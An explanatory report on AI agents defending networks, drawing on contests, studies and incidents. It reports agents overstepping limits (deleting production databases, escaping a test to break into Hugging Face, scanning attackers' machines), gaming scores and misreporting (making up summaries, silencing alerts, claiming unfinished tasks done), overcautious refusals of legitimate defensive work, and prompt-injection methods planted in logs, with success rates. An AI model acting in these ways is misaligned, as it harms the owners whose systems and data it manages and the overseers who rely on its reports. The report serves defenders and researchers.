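The best public evidence on agents with broad administrator access comes from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a series of US contests in which student teams run a simulated company's network while professional hackers attack it. The teams have to keep systems running, respond to business requests and resist the attackers, according to *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), an article from UT San Antonio, which hosts the national final.

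Teams earn points for keeping services up and completing business tasks. They lose points whenever the attackers get into their machines and steal data, according to a leader of the attackers quoted in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. A team that disconnected its mail server would protect it from attacks but lose the points for keeping it up. The Cyber Grand Challenge also penalized downtime, but in this competition people judge the business tasks, and the attackers can change tactics when a defense works.

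The students are strong opponents. UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* reports that more than 200 colleges and universities took part in the 2025 season, and only ten reached the national final.

### Claude's placings in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has entered its model Claude as a team in several of these contests.

| Contest | Claude's place | How its situation differed from the students' |
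|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted it less aggressively |
| Western regional final, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It had no physical devices, such as security cameras, to defend |
| Western regional final, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | It had 30 to 40 agents and no camera or industrial control panel |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | It had up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight people |

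The 2025 results come from Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), and The Star reports the result of the national final. The placing in the March 2026 regional comes from *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), a blog post by one of the attackers, who was trying to beat the AI team.

Claude placed highest relative to the field in the easiest contest, the 2025 qualifier. The national final was much harder, and all ten student teams in it had come through regional contests, but the agents still finished above four of them. Qweary writes that the agents came fifth in the western regional, from which only the top two teams could advance. Anthropic arranged for them to take part in the final anyway.

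A difference of one or two places means little, because the conditions varied so much. For the 2026 regional, Anthropic gave each student team $100 to spend on Claude, so the contest compared agents working mostly alone with people who had AI help. According to *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), organizers assigned two to four attackers to each team in the national final. The two who attacked the AI team used Claude themselves and sometimes left it running unattended. Other attackers might have done more or less damage.

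People did most of their work before the contests. The Star reports that the agents in the national final worked with little help from Anthropic's employees. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had built the tools that let Claude use a command line and had given separate agents specialized roles, such as securing the network or responding to incidents.

None of these accounts includes exact uptime figures. Anthropic reports that at the March 2025 regional, Claude's services withstood attacks that hurt the human teams' services more. By Qweary's account, the agents did worse a year later, falling behind most of the student teams on both uptime and points lost to the attackers. In the national final, the attackers planted malware on every team's network. When they activated it, Qweary writes, only one team's services stayed up. That was a student team, so the agents' services presumably failed.

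Business tasks may have made up for some of the agents' lost uptime at the 2026 regional. Qweary believes the agents submitted more responses to these tasks than all the student teams combined, but the organizers judged more than half of the agents' responses to be nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete.

### Mistakes the students didn't make

At the 2025 regional, Claude could never use one server because logging in started an animation of an aquarium drawn in text characters. The animation filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When the window was nearly full, Claude would summarize its progress for a new copy of itself, which would have no record of trying to log in. A researcher at Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*) that a person can stop the animation by pressing Control-C.

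At the 2025 qualifier, Claude was also working from repeated summaries and had an outdated version of its command tool. It eventually stopped defending the network and wrote pages of mock philosophy about it, including the line "Non-access defines perfect defense". Claude reported that the website was down and two other machines were locked or closed. The contest scored uptime, so a network in that state would lose points however secure it was. Anthropic does not fully understand why Claude behaved this way.

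The agents at the 2026 regional made mistakes that look more like overconfidence. They printed a letter to the attackers boasting that they had found the attackers' control server and several back doors. According to Qweary, the address in the letter was wrong, and one back door was a decoy Qweary had planted to give the defenders a false sense of security. The attackers replied by suggesting that the agents look more closely at their own services. After an attack on their router, the agents began shutting those services down, and many were slow to recover. The agents also broke the rules by scanning the attackers' machines, and the organizers had to step in.

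Students made serious mistakes too. In the national final, one student team gave a username and password to attackers posing as organizers. Another had left the password of a powerful account in a command history, where Qweary found it. The agents' failures are a bigger problem for a company mainly because they are harder to anticipate. Few employers would think to check whether an agent can cope with an animated fish, but they can train people not to share passwords.

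### Agents that investigate and advise

Researchers have studied agents in security operations centers mostly as advisers. The agents usually triage alerts, deciding whether to dismiss each one or escalate it to an analyst. A wrong dismissal can let an attack continue unnoticed, and a wrong escalation wastes the analyst's time.

Two doctoral students on the research team worked as analysts in the university's center for about 14 months and developed the agent there. For the last four months, other experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts. In more than 90% of cases, the analysts reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, based on how long they thought the work took by hand. The analysts and the agent disagreed on the verdict in seven cases, and the agent was clearly wrong in one.

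These are good results for a working deployment, but they don't give an error rate. If the agent was wrong and the analyst copied its conclusion, the two would appear to agree. Banstola and colleagues reduced this risk by making the agent's evidence easy to check. The agent presents its findings in the format analysts already use and attaches a screenshot of each lookup. The researchers think this did more than accuracy alone to persuade analysts to use the reports.

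Controlled tests are more informative about error rates. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts, and the other 1,022 were harmless. The study tested five common ways of organizing an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

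All five designs missed many attacks. The simplest, which made a few searches and then decided, did best but dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40%. The worst dismissed 158, or 70%, even though it wrote and answered questions to check its own conclusion. The checking corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones.

The agents often treated an empty search as proof of safety. One design, which uses each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An agent that searched the wrong hour of the logs for the mail server's strange visitor would find nothing and might dismiss the alert. The agents also put no more effort into investigating alerts they dismissed than alerts they escalated, although only escalated alerts are reviewed again.

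Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the investigator's private reasoning, and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than in the other designs, and the deciding agent can order another round of searches if something important is missing. This system missed only 3.1% of the attacks, or seven alerts, and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well in the same setup, so how the agents were organized seems to have mattered more than which model they used.

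The alerts were unusually easy to sort, however, because two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated every alert from those two would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, outperforming every agent. Nobody could have known in advance that this would work, and on another network the same alerts might be mostly harmless. Still, the experiment doesn't show that agents do better at triage than a well-tuned narrow tool.

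Attacks made up 18% of the sample, far more than in most real queues. The published scores imply that the best system wrongly escalated about 12 harmless alerts, or 1.2% of them. If only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, about 8% of the system's escalations would be correct at the same error rates. That may be acceptable when an escalation only sends the alert to an analyst, but it would be a poor basis for isolating computers automatically.

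Other tests give similar or better detection rates, with more false alarms. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents (2.9%) and accepted 85 of 319 false alarms as real (27%). According to figures cited in the paper, human analysts typically miss 10–15% of incidents and accept 20–30% of false alarms. By those figures, the agent misses fewer incidents than people do and accepts false alarms about as often. But the human figures come from general operational data, so the agent and the analysts weren't tested on the same cases.

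Overall accuracy can hide missed attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97.1% of the alerts in one dataset correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. The dataset contained only 35 alerts, and a program that dismissed every alert would have been 86% accurate.

### Agents that contain intrusions

Agents do much worse when they can act on their conclusions. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in a simulator. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to other computers and tries to steal data. The defending agent has up to 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block internet domains, reset user accounts and submit a report. Only its actions count as containment, whatever its report says.

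The table gives results for 40 episodes per model. The last column is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action, counting only episodes in which the agent contained anything.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Wrong at least once when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 4.1 | 83% |
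| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 8.6 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 10.6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 9.0 | 70% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually isolated or blocked something harmless as well. Barnes considers Claude the best calibrated because it investigated longest and had the fewest episodes with a wrong action. Much of this difference comes from Claude acting less often. In the episodes where Claude did contain something, it was wrong at least once 72% of the time, a slightly higher rate than DeepSeek's.

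The agents often acted before checking the evidence. Depending on the model, they took 46–63% of their containment actions, such as isolating a server, without first retrieving trustworthy evidence about the computer, domain or account in question.

The simulator runs no real software, 40 episodes is a small sample, and every scenario contained planted text meant to mislead the agent, so error rates on a company's network may not match these exactly. But the agents had only three kinds of containment action, so limiting an agent to a few kinds of action doesn't stop it from isolating the wrong computer. The learned defenders tested on virtual machines had the same weakness.

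The evidence therefore supports giving agents much more freedom to investigate intrusions than to contain them. An agent that correctly identifies an intrusion can save an analyst hours, even if it also recommends isolating two healthy laptops, because the analyst can ignore that advice. If the agent could isolate laptops without approval, the two employees using them would lose network access.

### When the model refuses to help

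Unlike a traffic filter, a language model may refuse to inspect an attack because it looks dangerous. Developers train their models, and add separate safeguards, to block requests that could help an attacker. Defenders' requests can look similar because they have to work with the same malicious code and attack commands.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent ran on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models helped detect the attack by separating real signals from routine noise. To reconstruct the attack, staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

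The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They used it to finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, citing Hugging Face's later technical report. According to that report, the models refused a large part of the work, so they may have done some of it. The timing was fortunate, since the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only in mid-June (Fortune, 2026).

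Refusals of this kind have also affected ordinary defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests to language models from students defending their networks in the national collegiate competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about analyzing logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 least often, at 6.6%. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the Hugging Face case shows that the problem persisted into mid-2026.

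Models were more likely to refuse a request when told that the work was authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned contest, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the gap can't be fully explained by students mentioning authorization when they asked for something more sensitive. Attackers often pretend to be authorized, and Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

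This could cause problems for autonomous agents, whose standing instructions usually describe them as authorized defenders. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. An agent might instead skip the step and report the job as finished, leaving the mail server unprotected without anyone knowing.

Safeguards also slow attackers, at least those who use the same commercial models. In the 2026 national final, Qweary's Claude-based attack agents repeatedly refused to touch a simulated water treatment plant, and other attackers had similar trouble. Agents that had found the plant on their own and had the simulation explained to them proceeded, while those simply told to attack it refused. At the regional a month earlier, one session began refusing every request, but a new session with the same instructions worked. Refusals that depend on wording and vary between sessions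 are hard to test for, so a successful rehearsal doesn't guarantee that an agent will cooperate in an emergency.

Providers can make exceptions for legitimate security work, but approval takes time. When Anthropic flagged Qweary's account during the national final, Qweary filled out a form in the evening and had approval by morning. That was fast enough for a contest that paused overnight, but the intruder at Hugging Face worked through a weekend. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on testing AI systems, advises having a tested replacement model ready instead of relying on an exception.

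Hugging Face gives similar advice but stresses that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. The university's security center likewise ran its agent locally to keep names and internal addresses on its network.

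## Why might an agent told to secure a network damage it?

An agent can correctly identify an intruder and still damage the network it is protecting. Its instructions may reward the damage, it may not know what depends on a machine it shuts down, or its account may have far more permissions than the job requires. There seems to be no public case of a defensive agent destroying part of its own network. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that deleted production systems, the live systems a business runs on, and from two cyber evaluations in which agents attacked outsiders.

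### Ten computers and twelve alerts

Suppose the company with the mail server has ten computers: the mail server, a login server that checks everyone's passwords, and eight laptops. Twelve alerts are open. An intruder on two of the laptops caused ten of them, and the supplier's broken script, which still connects to the mail server every night, caused the other two. The alert software closes an alert if its cause doesn't recur within a day. The company tells an agent to secure the network and will judge it by how few alerts are open at the end of the week.

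"Fewest open alerts" is a proxy objective. It is sensible in ordinary use, since alerts usually close because somebody has dealt with the problem, but the agent has at least four ways to close them.

| Plan | Open alerts | Computers working | Working computers minus open alerts | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the flaw and clean the two laptops | 2 | 10 | 8 | The intruder is gone |
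| Isolate all ten computers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody can work |
| Delete the three computers with alerts | 0 | 7 | 7 | The intruder is gone, and so is the mail |
| Silence the alerts | 0 | 10 | 10 | The intruder stays, and nobody knows |

Ranking the plans only by how few alerts remain open puts patching last, because the supplier's harmless script keeps raising its two alerts. The other three plans, all destructive shortcuts, tie for first.

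The obvious remedy is to add a term for uptime. If each working computer earns a point and each open alert costs one, patching beats isolation and deletion. Silencing the alerts still wins. Changing the weights doesn't help. Let w be the value of a working computer, so that

score = w × (computers working) − (open alerts).

Patching beats isolation when w is above 0.2 and beats deletion when w is above two-thirds. It never beats silencing the alerts, because silencing keeps just as many computers working and leaves fewer alerts open.

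The uptime term also doesn't penalize some kinds of destruction. An agent could delete the three computers, losing the company's mail, and build empty replacements with the same names. All ten computers would then be working, the script would raise its two alerts again, and the plan would score 8, the same as patching.

To rule out silencing, the company would have to count the computers the intruder controls. A simulator can count them because it has a complete record, and Bates and colleagues used that record to score their learned defenders. A company mostly infers the number from its alerts, which the agent has just switched off. The company would do better to deny the agent access to the alert settings.

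A general-purpose agent has not trained on this company's score, as a learned defender would have, but sometimes a description of the measure is enough to make it aim for a high score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as behavior that scores highly but that the model's developers or users did not intend. In one test, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. The prompt explained that a script would check only that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarize was missing, read the script, and made up a summary. An agent that has to explain every alert before closing it could make up explanations in the same way.

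### Why more actions mean more shortcuts

Whether a measure is good enough depends on what the system can do. With the uptime term included, a narrow tool that could only patch or isolate computers would patch, because patching scores 8 points and isolating scores 0. It would still patch if it could also delete computers, but if it could change the alert settings as well, its highest-scoring plan would be to silence the alerts. Under the same measure, adding actions can never lower the best available score, but it can make the highest-scoring plan much worse for the owner.

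A rough calculation shows how fast the problem can grow. If each available plan had an independent chance q of being a shortcut that outscores honest work, the chance that n plans included no shortcut would be

(1 − q)^n.

If q is one in a thousand, a set of ten plans would be free of shortcuts 99% of the time, a set of a thousand 37% of the time, and a set of ten thousand about 0.005% of the time. An engineer can examine ten plans and remove the bad ones, but not ten thousand.

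Real plans are not independent, and an agent considers only a few of them. Unlike a learned defender, a language model was also trained on a great deal of text about what companies value, so it has some reason to reject a plan that destroys the mail even if the score ignores mail. The number of available shortcuts therefore probably grows much faster than the number agents take, but the owner can no longer rule shortcuts out by reading a list.

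### Missing knowledge, endless tasks and excess authority

An agent with a perfect measure could still do damage if it didn't know what depends on what. Isolating the login server could lock out every employee, including the engineer who would have to reverse it, even though the step may seem to affect only one computer in ten.

The best evidence on this cause comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and ran five current models on them. Almost every incident also had a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the incident report. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

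In one of these incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had declared a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent has to fix a small bug in a program whose tests use the live database. If the agent runs the tests to check its work, it wipes the records. Current models wiped them in about half the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, no records were lost in any of the 15 runs.

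The agents usually showed no sign of recognizing the danger. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful runs by two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard, but it never named the hazard before acting. The researchers then took the incidents that each model repeated most often and added a note stating the hazard and its consequence after every tool output. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. With a neutral note of the same length, the five models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

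But agents sometimes caused harm even after identifying the hazard. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of its 49 harmful runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 22 of 49.

A third cause is a task that gives the agent no acceptable way to stop. "Secure this network" has no natural end, and "close every alert" may be impossible to do honestly. In the ten-computer example, only the supplier can fix the script, so an agent that has to keep working until no alerts remain will run out of honest options and have only dishonest ones left. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 failures reported by users of coding tools. When agents in the study couldn't complete a task, they often altered the computer's setup, suppressed error messages or said they had finished. Giving an agent a way to report that a task is impossible can reduce this behavior.

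The remaining cause is that the agent has more authority than its task requires. An agent that only has to repair two laptops doesn't need an account that can delete the mail server. If it has such an account and mistakes the mail server for one of the laptops, it can destroy the mail.

Owners often try to narrow an agent's authority with instructions, which have some effect. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks and counted how often it did something outside the scope of the request, such as deleting unrelated files. The rate was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do and 17.1% when it didn't. *SNARE* (2026) reports such behavior in about one in five harmless tasks across various agents and models. Its scenarios were designed to elicit it, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

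An agent can also lose its instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a user who told an assistant to suggest which emails to delete, but not to delete any. The assistant lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation, and it deleted more than 200 emails. An account without permission to delete emails would have prevented this even after the assistant lost the instruction.

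### Production systems that agents deleted

Several other agents have deleted production systems since the Replit case. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

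A single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the database and its backups. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors as well as the agent. This is reasonable, because the agent broke a rule, but the provider's design let one mistake destroy both the data and the backups.

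Wang and colleagues also list a case in which Claude Code removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a community website, with a command that dismantles everything a configuration tool has built. They reconstructed the incident and attribute it to an out-of-date record of which systems existed. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026).

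Amazon denies that its coding agent, Kiro, was to blame for an outage at its cloud business in December 2025. A system went down after engineers let Kiro make some changes. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that unnamed sources said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and it called the Financial Times' claim of a second outage entirely false.

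These accounts of the December outage are compatible. Hart (2026) explains in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Those permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has an interest in not pursuing that question. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, which is a sensible remedy under either account.

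Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the Kiro deletion. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 30 attempts, and using older models or revising the scenario didn't change the outcome. This doesn't rule out that the agent was at fault, because public reports say little about what it had seen before it acted. Reports can also wrongly blame an agent. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported the loss of a finished television season in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. According to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster's own investigation found human error.

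Such accidents appear to be common among reported harms. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker, and 32 involved lost data. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a drastic step without a check that a human process would have required (21). Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures in their catalog as high or critical severity, and 134 included destructive operations.

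*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. The 92 include failures of machines such as robots. Only 38 involved a generative AI system that took the action itself, and 34 of those caused harm. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, but they say that their counts are not failure rates. Failures are much more likely to make the news than uneventful work, and nobody knows how many agents worked on production systems without incident during the same period.

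None of these cases involved an agent assigned to defend a network. Wang and colleagues sort their incidents into ten settings, such as coding, payments and cloud operations, and network defense isn't one of them. Few companies have given defensive agents this much authority, and those that have may not publish their accidents. The closest example comes from the 2026 regional competition, in which Claude's agents shut down many of their own services after an attack on their router.

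The deletions are also weak evidence that agents will exploit a bad measure, which is the danger in the ten-computer example. Most of them look like mistakes about what a command would destroy, made worse by excessive permissions. An agent might delete a database, for example, because it thinks it is working on a test copy. Better evidence comes from tests in which agents had a definite goal and couldn't reach it honestly.

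### Two tests in which agents attacked outsiders

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of whether OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks and, without any person directing them, broke into its systems to look for them.

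Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The longer agents could work, the more likely they were to take part.

Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. The company says this general kind of cheating became more common as the models involved were trained, although most of it was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files.

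Wang and colleagues reproduced the first step of the incident on a small scale. They ran 70 agents and withheld a necessary key from half of them. Eleven of those 35 asked for the key on a shared message board that nobody had told them to use. Another run added an explicit rule against messaging and a sentence about scoring, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. A prohibition in the prompt is therefore weak protection when an agent has no other way to finish its task.

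The second incident took place later the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026).

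AISI's tasks had a similar defect. A setup error left them with no apparent solution, and AISI told Cyber Daily that this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. But the error can't be the full explanation, because Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some cases an agent went straight to the harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

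The agents may have thought that everything they touched was part of the test. When AISI disclosed the incident, it couldn't tell whether they had, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If they had, the attacks were partly due to missing knowledge, and telling the agents which targets were real might have prevented some of them.

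Neither incident shows how often a defending agent would misbehave. Both tests were about attacking, and in both the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' models normally have. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its usual product software and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside the task. OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, but instructions written for real work plausibly make a large difference.

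The agents' response to a blocked task is more likely to carry over to network defense. Both sets of agents had a definite goal and broad tools, and many crossed a boundary when the permitted route didn't work. Defending agents will also face blocked tasks, such as an alert whose cause only a supplier can fix. They would already hold an administrator's credentials, so they could do damage without breaking into anything.

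People may also let a misbehaving agent continue, because odd behavior is easy to excuse when it resembles the assigned work. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff traced it to the test and let the test continue. A defending agent has good reasons to scan machines and log in to servers at three in the morning, so its owner could easily make the same mistake.

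### Do newer models take fewer shortcuts?

There is some evidence for the most hopeful reply, that these are faults of particular models and that developers are correcting them. When Wang and colleagues reran 63 of their reconstructions with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. It also avoided five mistakes that at least four of those models had made. Only older or weaker models failed another 23 reconstructions, so current models probably no longer make some of the reported mistakes.

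The gain is smaller than it first appears. The uncertainty range for Sonnet 5.5 is 9% to 18%, which includes the best earlier model's 15%. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 30 other reconstructions, so nobody knows how the model would have behaved in those. These percentages don't apply to ordinary work, because every run contained a hazard that an agent had previously failed to avoid.

Progress in AI can also make shortcuts more common, because the training that makes agents better at hard tasks seems to make them better at exploiting the scoring too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after the reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason through problems. Specification gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. Giving a model more room to reason also raised the rate slightly on average, though the effect varied between tasks. The models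 date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may have improved their training since.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models used a particular shortcut less often when told not to, except for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely used it anyway. But the researchers knew which shortcut to prohibit. The owner of the ten computers might forbid deletion and isolation but forget about the alert settings.

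For accidents like the Replit deletion, the choice of model may matter less than the state of the network. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, differences between the reconstructed incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between the models explained only 2%. All five models failed in 18 of the reconstructions, and none failed in 51. The models were all in use at about the same time, so the 2% is weak evidence of what a much better model could do. For now, a company would probably prevent more accidents by separating its test database from its live one than by switching to another vendor's model.

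## Can an attacker steer the defending agent?

An attacker has some influence over any defense that reacts to them. With a traffic filter, an attacker can at worst trick it into blocking the wrong people. An agent reads text that the attacker partly wrote and may act on it with an administrator's account, so it could do much more damage. In the most relevant test so far, attackers with no account on the system got agents to choose a harmful repair nine times out of ten.

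### Forged addresses and blocked partners

Every packet on a network carries its sender's address, and for some kinds of traffic nothing checks that the address is genuine. If the company's filter blocks any address that sends a certain kind of probe, an attacker can cut off the supplier by sending such probes with the supplier's address on them. Network Computing describes how one person could forge packets from every address belonging to AOL, then a major internet provider, and so cut an organization off from all of AOL's users. Wimer (2003), in *Active response... some thoughts*, a mailing-list post from a vendor of intrusion prevention software, warned that blocking whole addresses could turn such software into a denial-of-service tool.

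The attacker can choose the victim here but not the action. A forged probe can't make the filter delete mail or create an account, because neither is on the filter's list of actions. The company can work out the worst case in advance, which is losing contact with outside addresses until someone lifts the blocks.

Administrators can reduce even that with the exemptions and short blocks they already use against false alarms. Alert Logic, a security company, describes a system that removes each block from the firewall after a set time. *Blacklisting Hosts and Networks*, from a firewall manual, also describes options to block only one service and to leave existing connections open. Cisco's blocking software allows up to 250 blocks at once by default, which also limits how many addresses a forger can cut off.

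These measures don't stop a persistent attacker. If each block lasts ten minutes, 144 forged packets a day will keep the supplier out until someone exempts its address from blocking. The filter will then never block that address, even if an intruder takes over the supplier's computer. But the company can estimate the harm from both the blocks and the exemption.

Attackers can also mislead learned defenders. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos et al., 2026) cites earlier studies in which attackers with partial control of the network influenced such defenders by tampering with their logs and alerts. An attacker may need much less access to mislead an agent that reads text.

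### Data and instructions in one stream

A language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and everything its tools return as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the model processes the markers and the contents together. Text planted by an attacker can therefore influence what the model does next, even when it conflicts with the real instructions.

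In most prompt injection, the attacker has to place text somewhere and hope that an agent reads it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a monitored network already collects text from its attackers for the defending agent to read. Security logs record attempted usernames, requested web addresses and similar details because they may be evidence, and the attacker chooses all of them. Emails and uploaded files let the attacker write even more.

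Some designs give attackers more opportunity to steer the agent. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) describe an agent they built to investigate intruders who touch a decoy, a storage area with no legitimate users. If the decoy accepts files, intruders can write whatever they like in a place they expect a defender to examine. The researchers specify a protection against this and consider it essential before any real deployment, but their prototype doesn't include it.

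In the mail-server example, the overlong username could contain an instruction, like the earlier sentence about the auditors, or a false statement about the server. The false statement may be harder to resist because the agent can believe it without disobeying anyone. An agent investigating a fault needs an explanation, and the log seems to provide one. If the agent accepts the false explanation, it may weaken the server while trying to repair it.

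### Tests on log analysts and repair agents

Pandey and Bhujang tested a language model, GPT-4o mini, as a defensive log analyst that could report but not act. For each test condition, they generated 200 artificial log records and planted text in the 120 that showed attacks. The model had to classify the records, summarize them or recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text against four setups, three of which included some protection.

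The three middle columns of the table show the success rate of whichever kind of planted text worked best. The last column shows the average success rate of all four kinds across all three tasks.

| Protection | Attack classified as harmless | Misleading summary | Unsafe recommendation | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Log fields labeled as untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
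| Labels plus removal of suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% | 13.2% |
| Labels plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% | 11.8% |

The averages overstate how well the protections work because they include kinds of text that rarely worked and that a real attacker would soon abandon. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. False claims of authority worked best on the unprotected classifier. In the collegiate competition, by contrast, models refused more often when students said their work was authorized.

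Misleading summaries were also hard to spot. The model seldom called an attack harmless outright. More often it left the attack out or played it down, so software that checks summaries for the word "benign" would miss most of the misleading ones.

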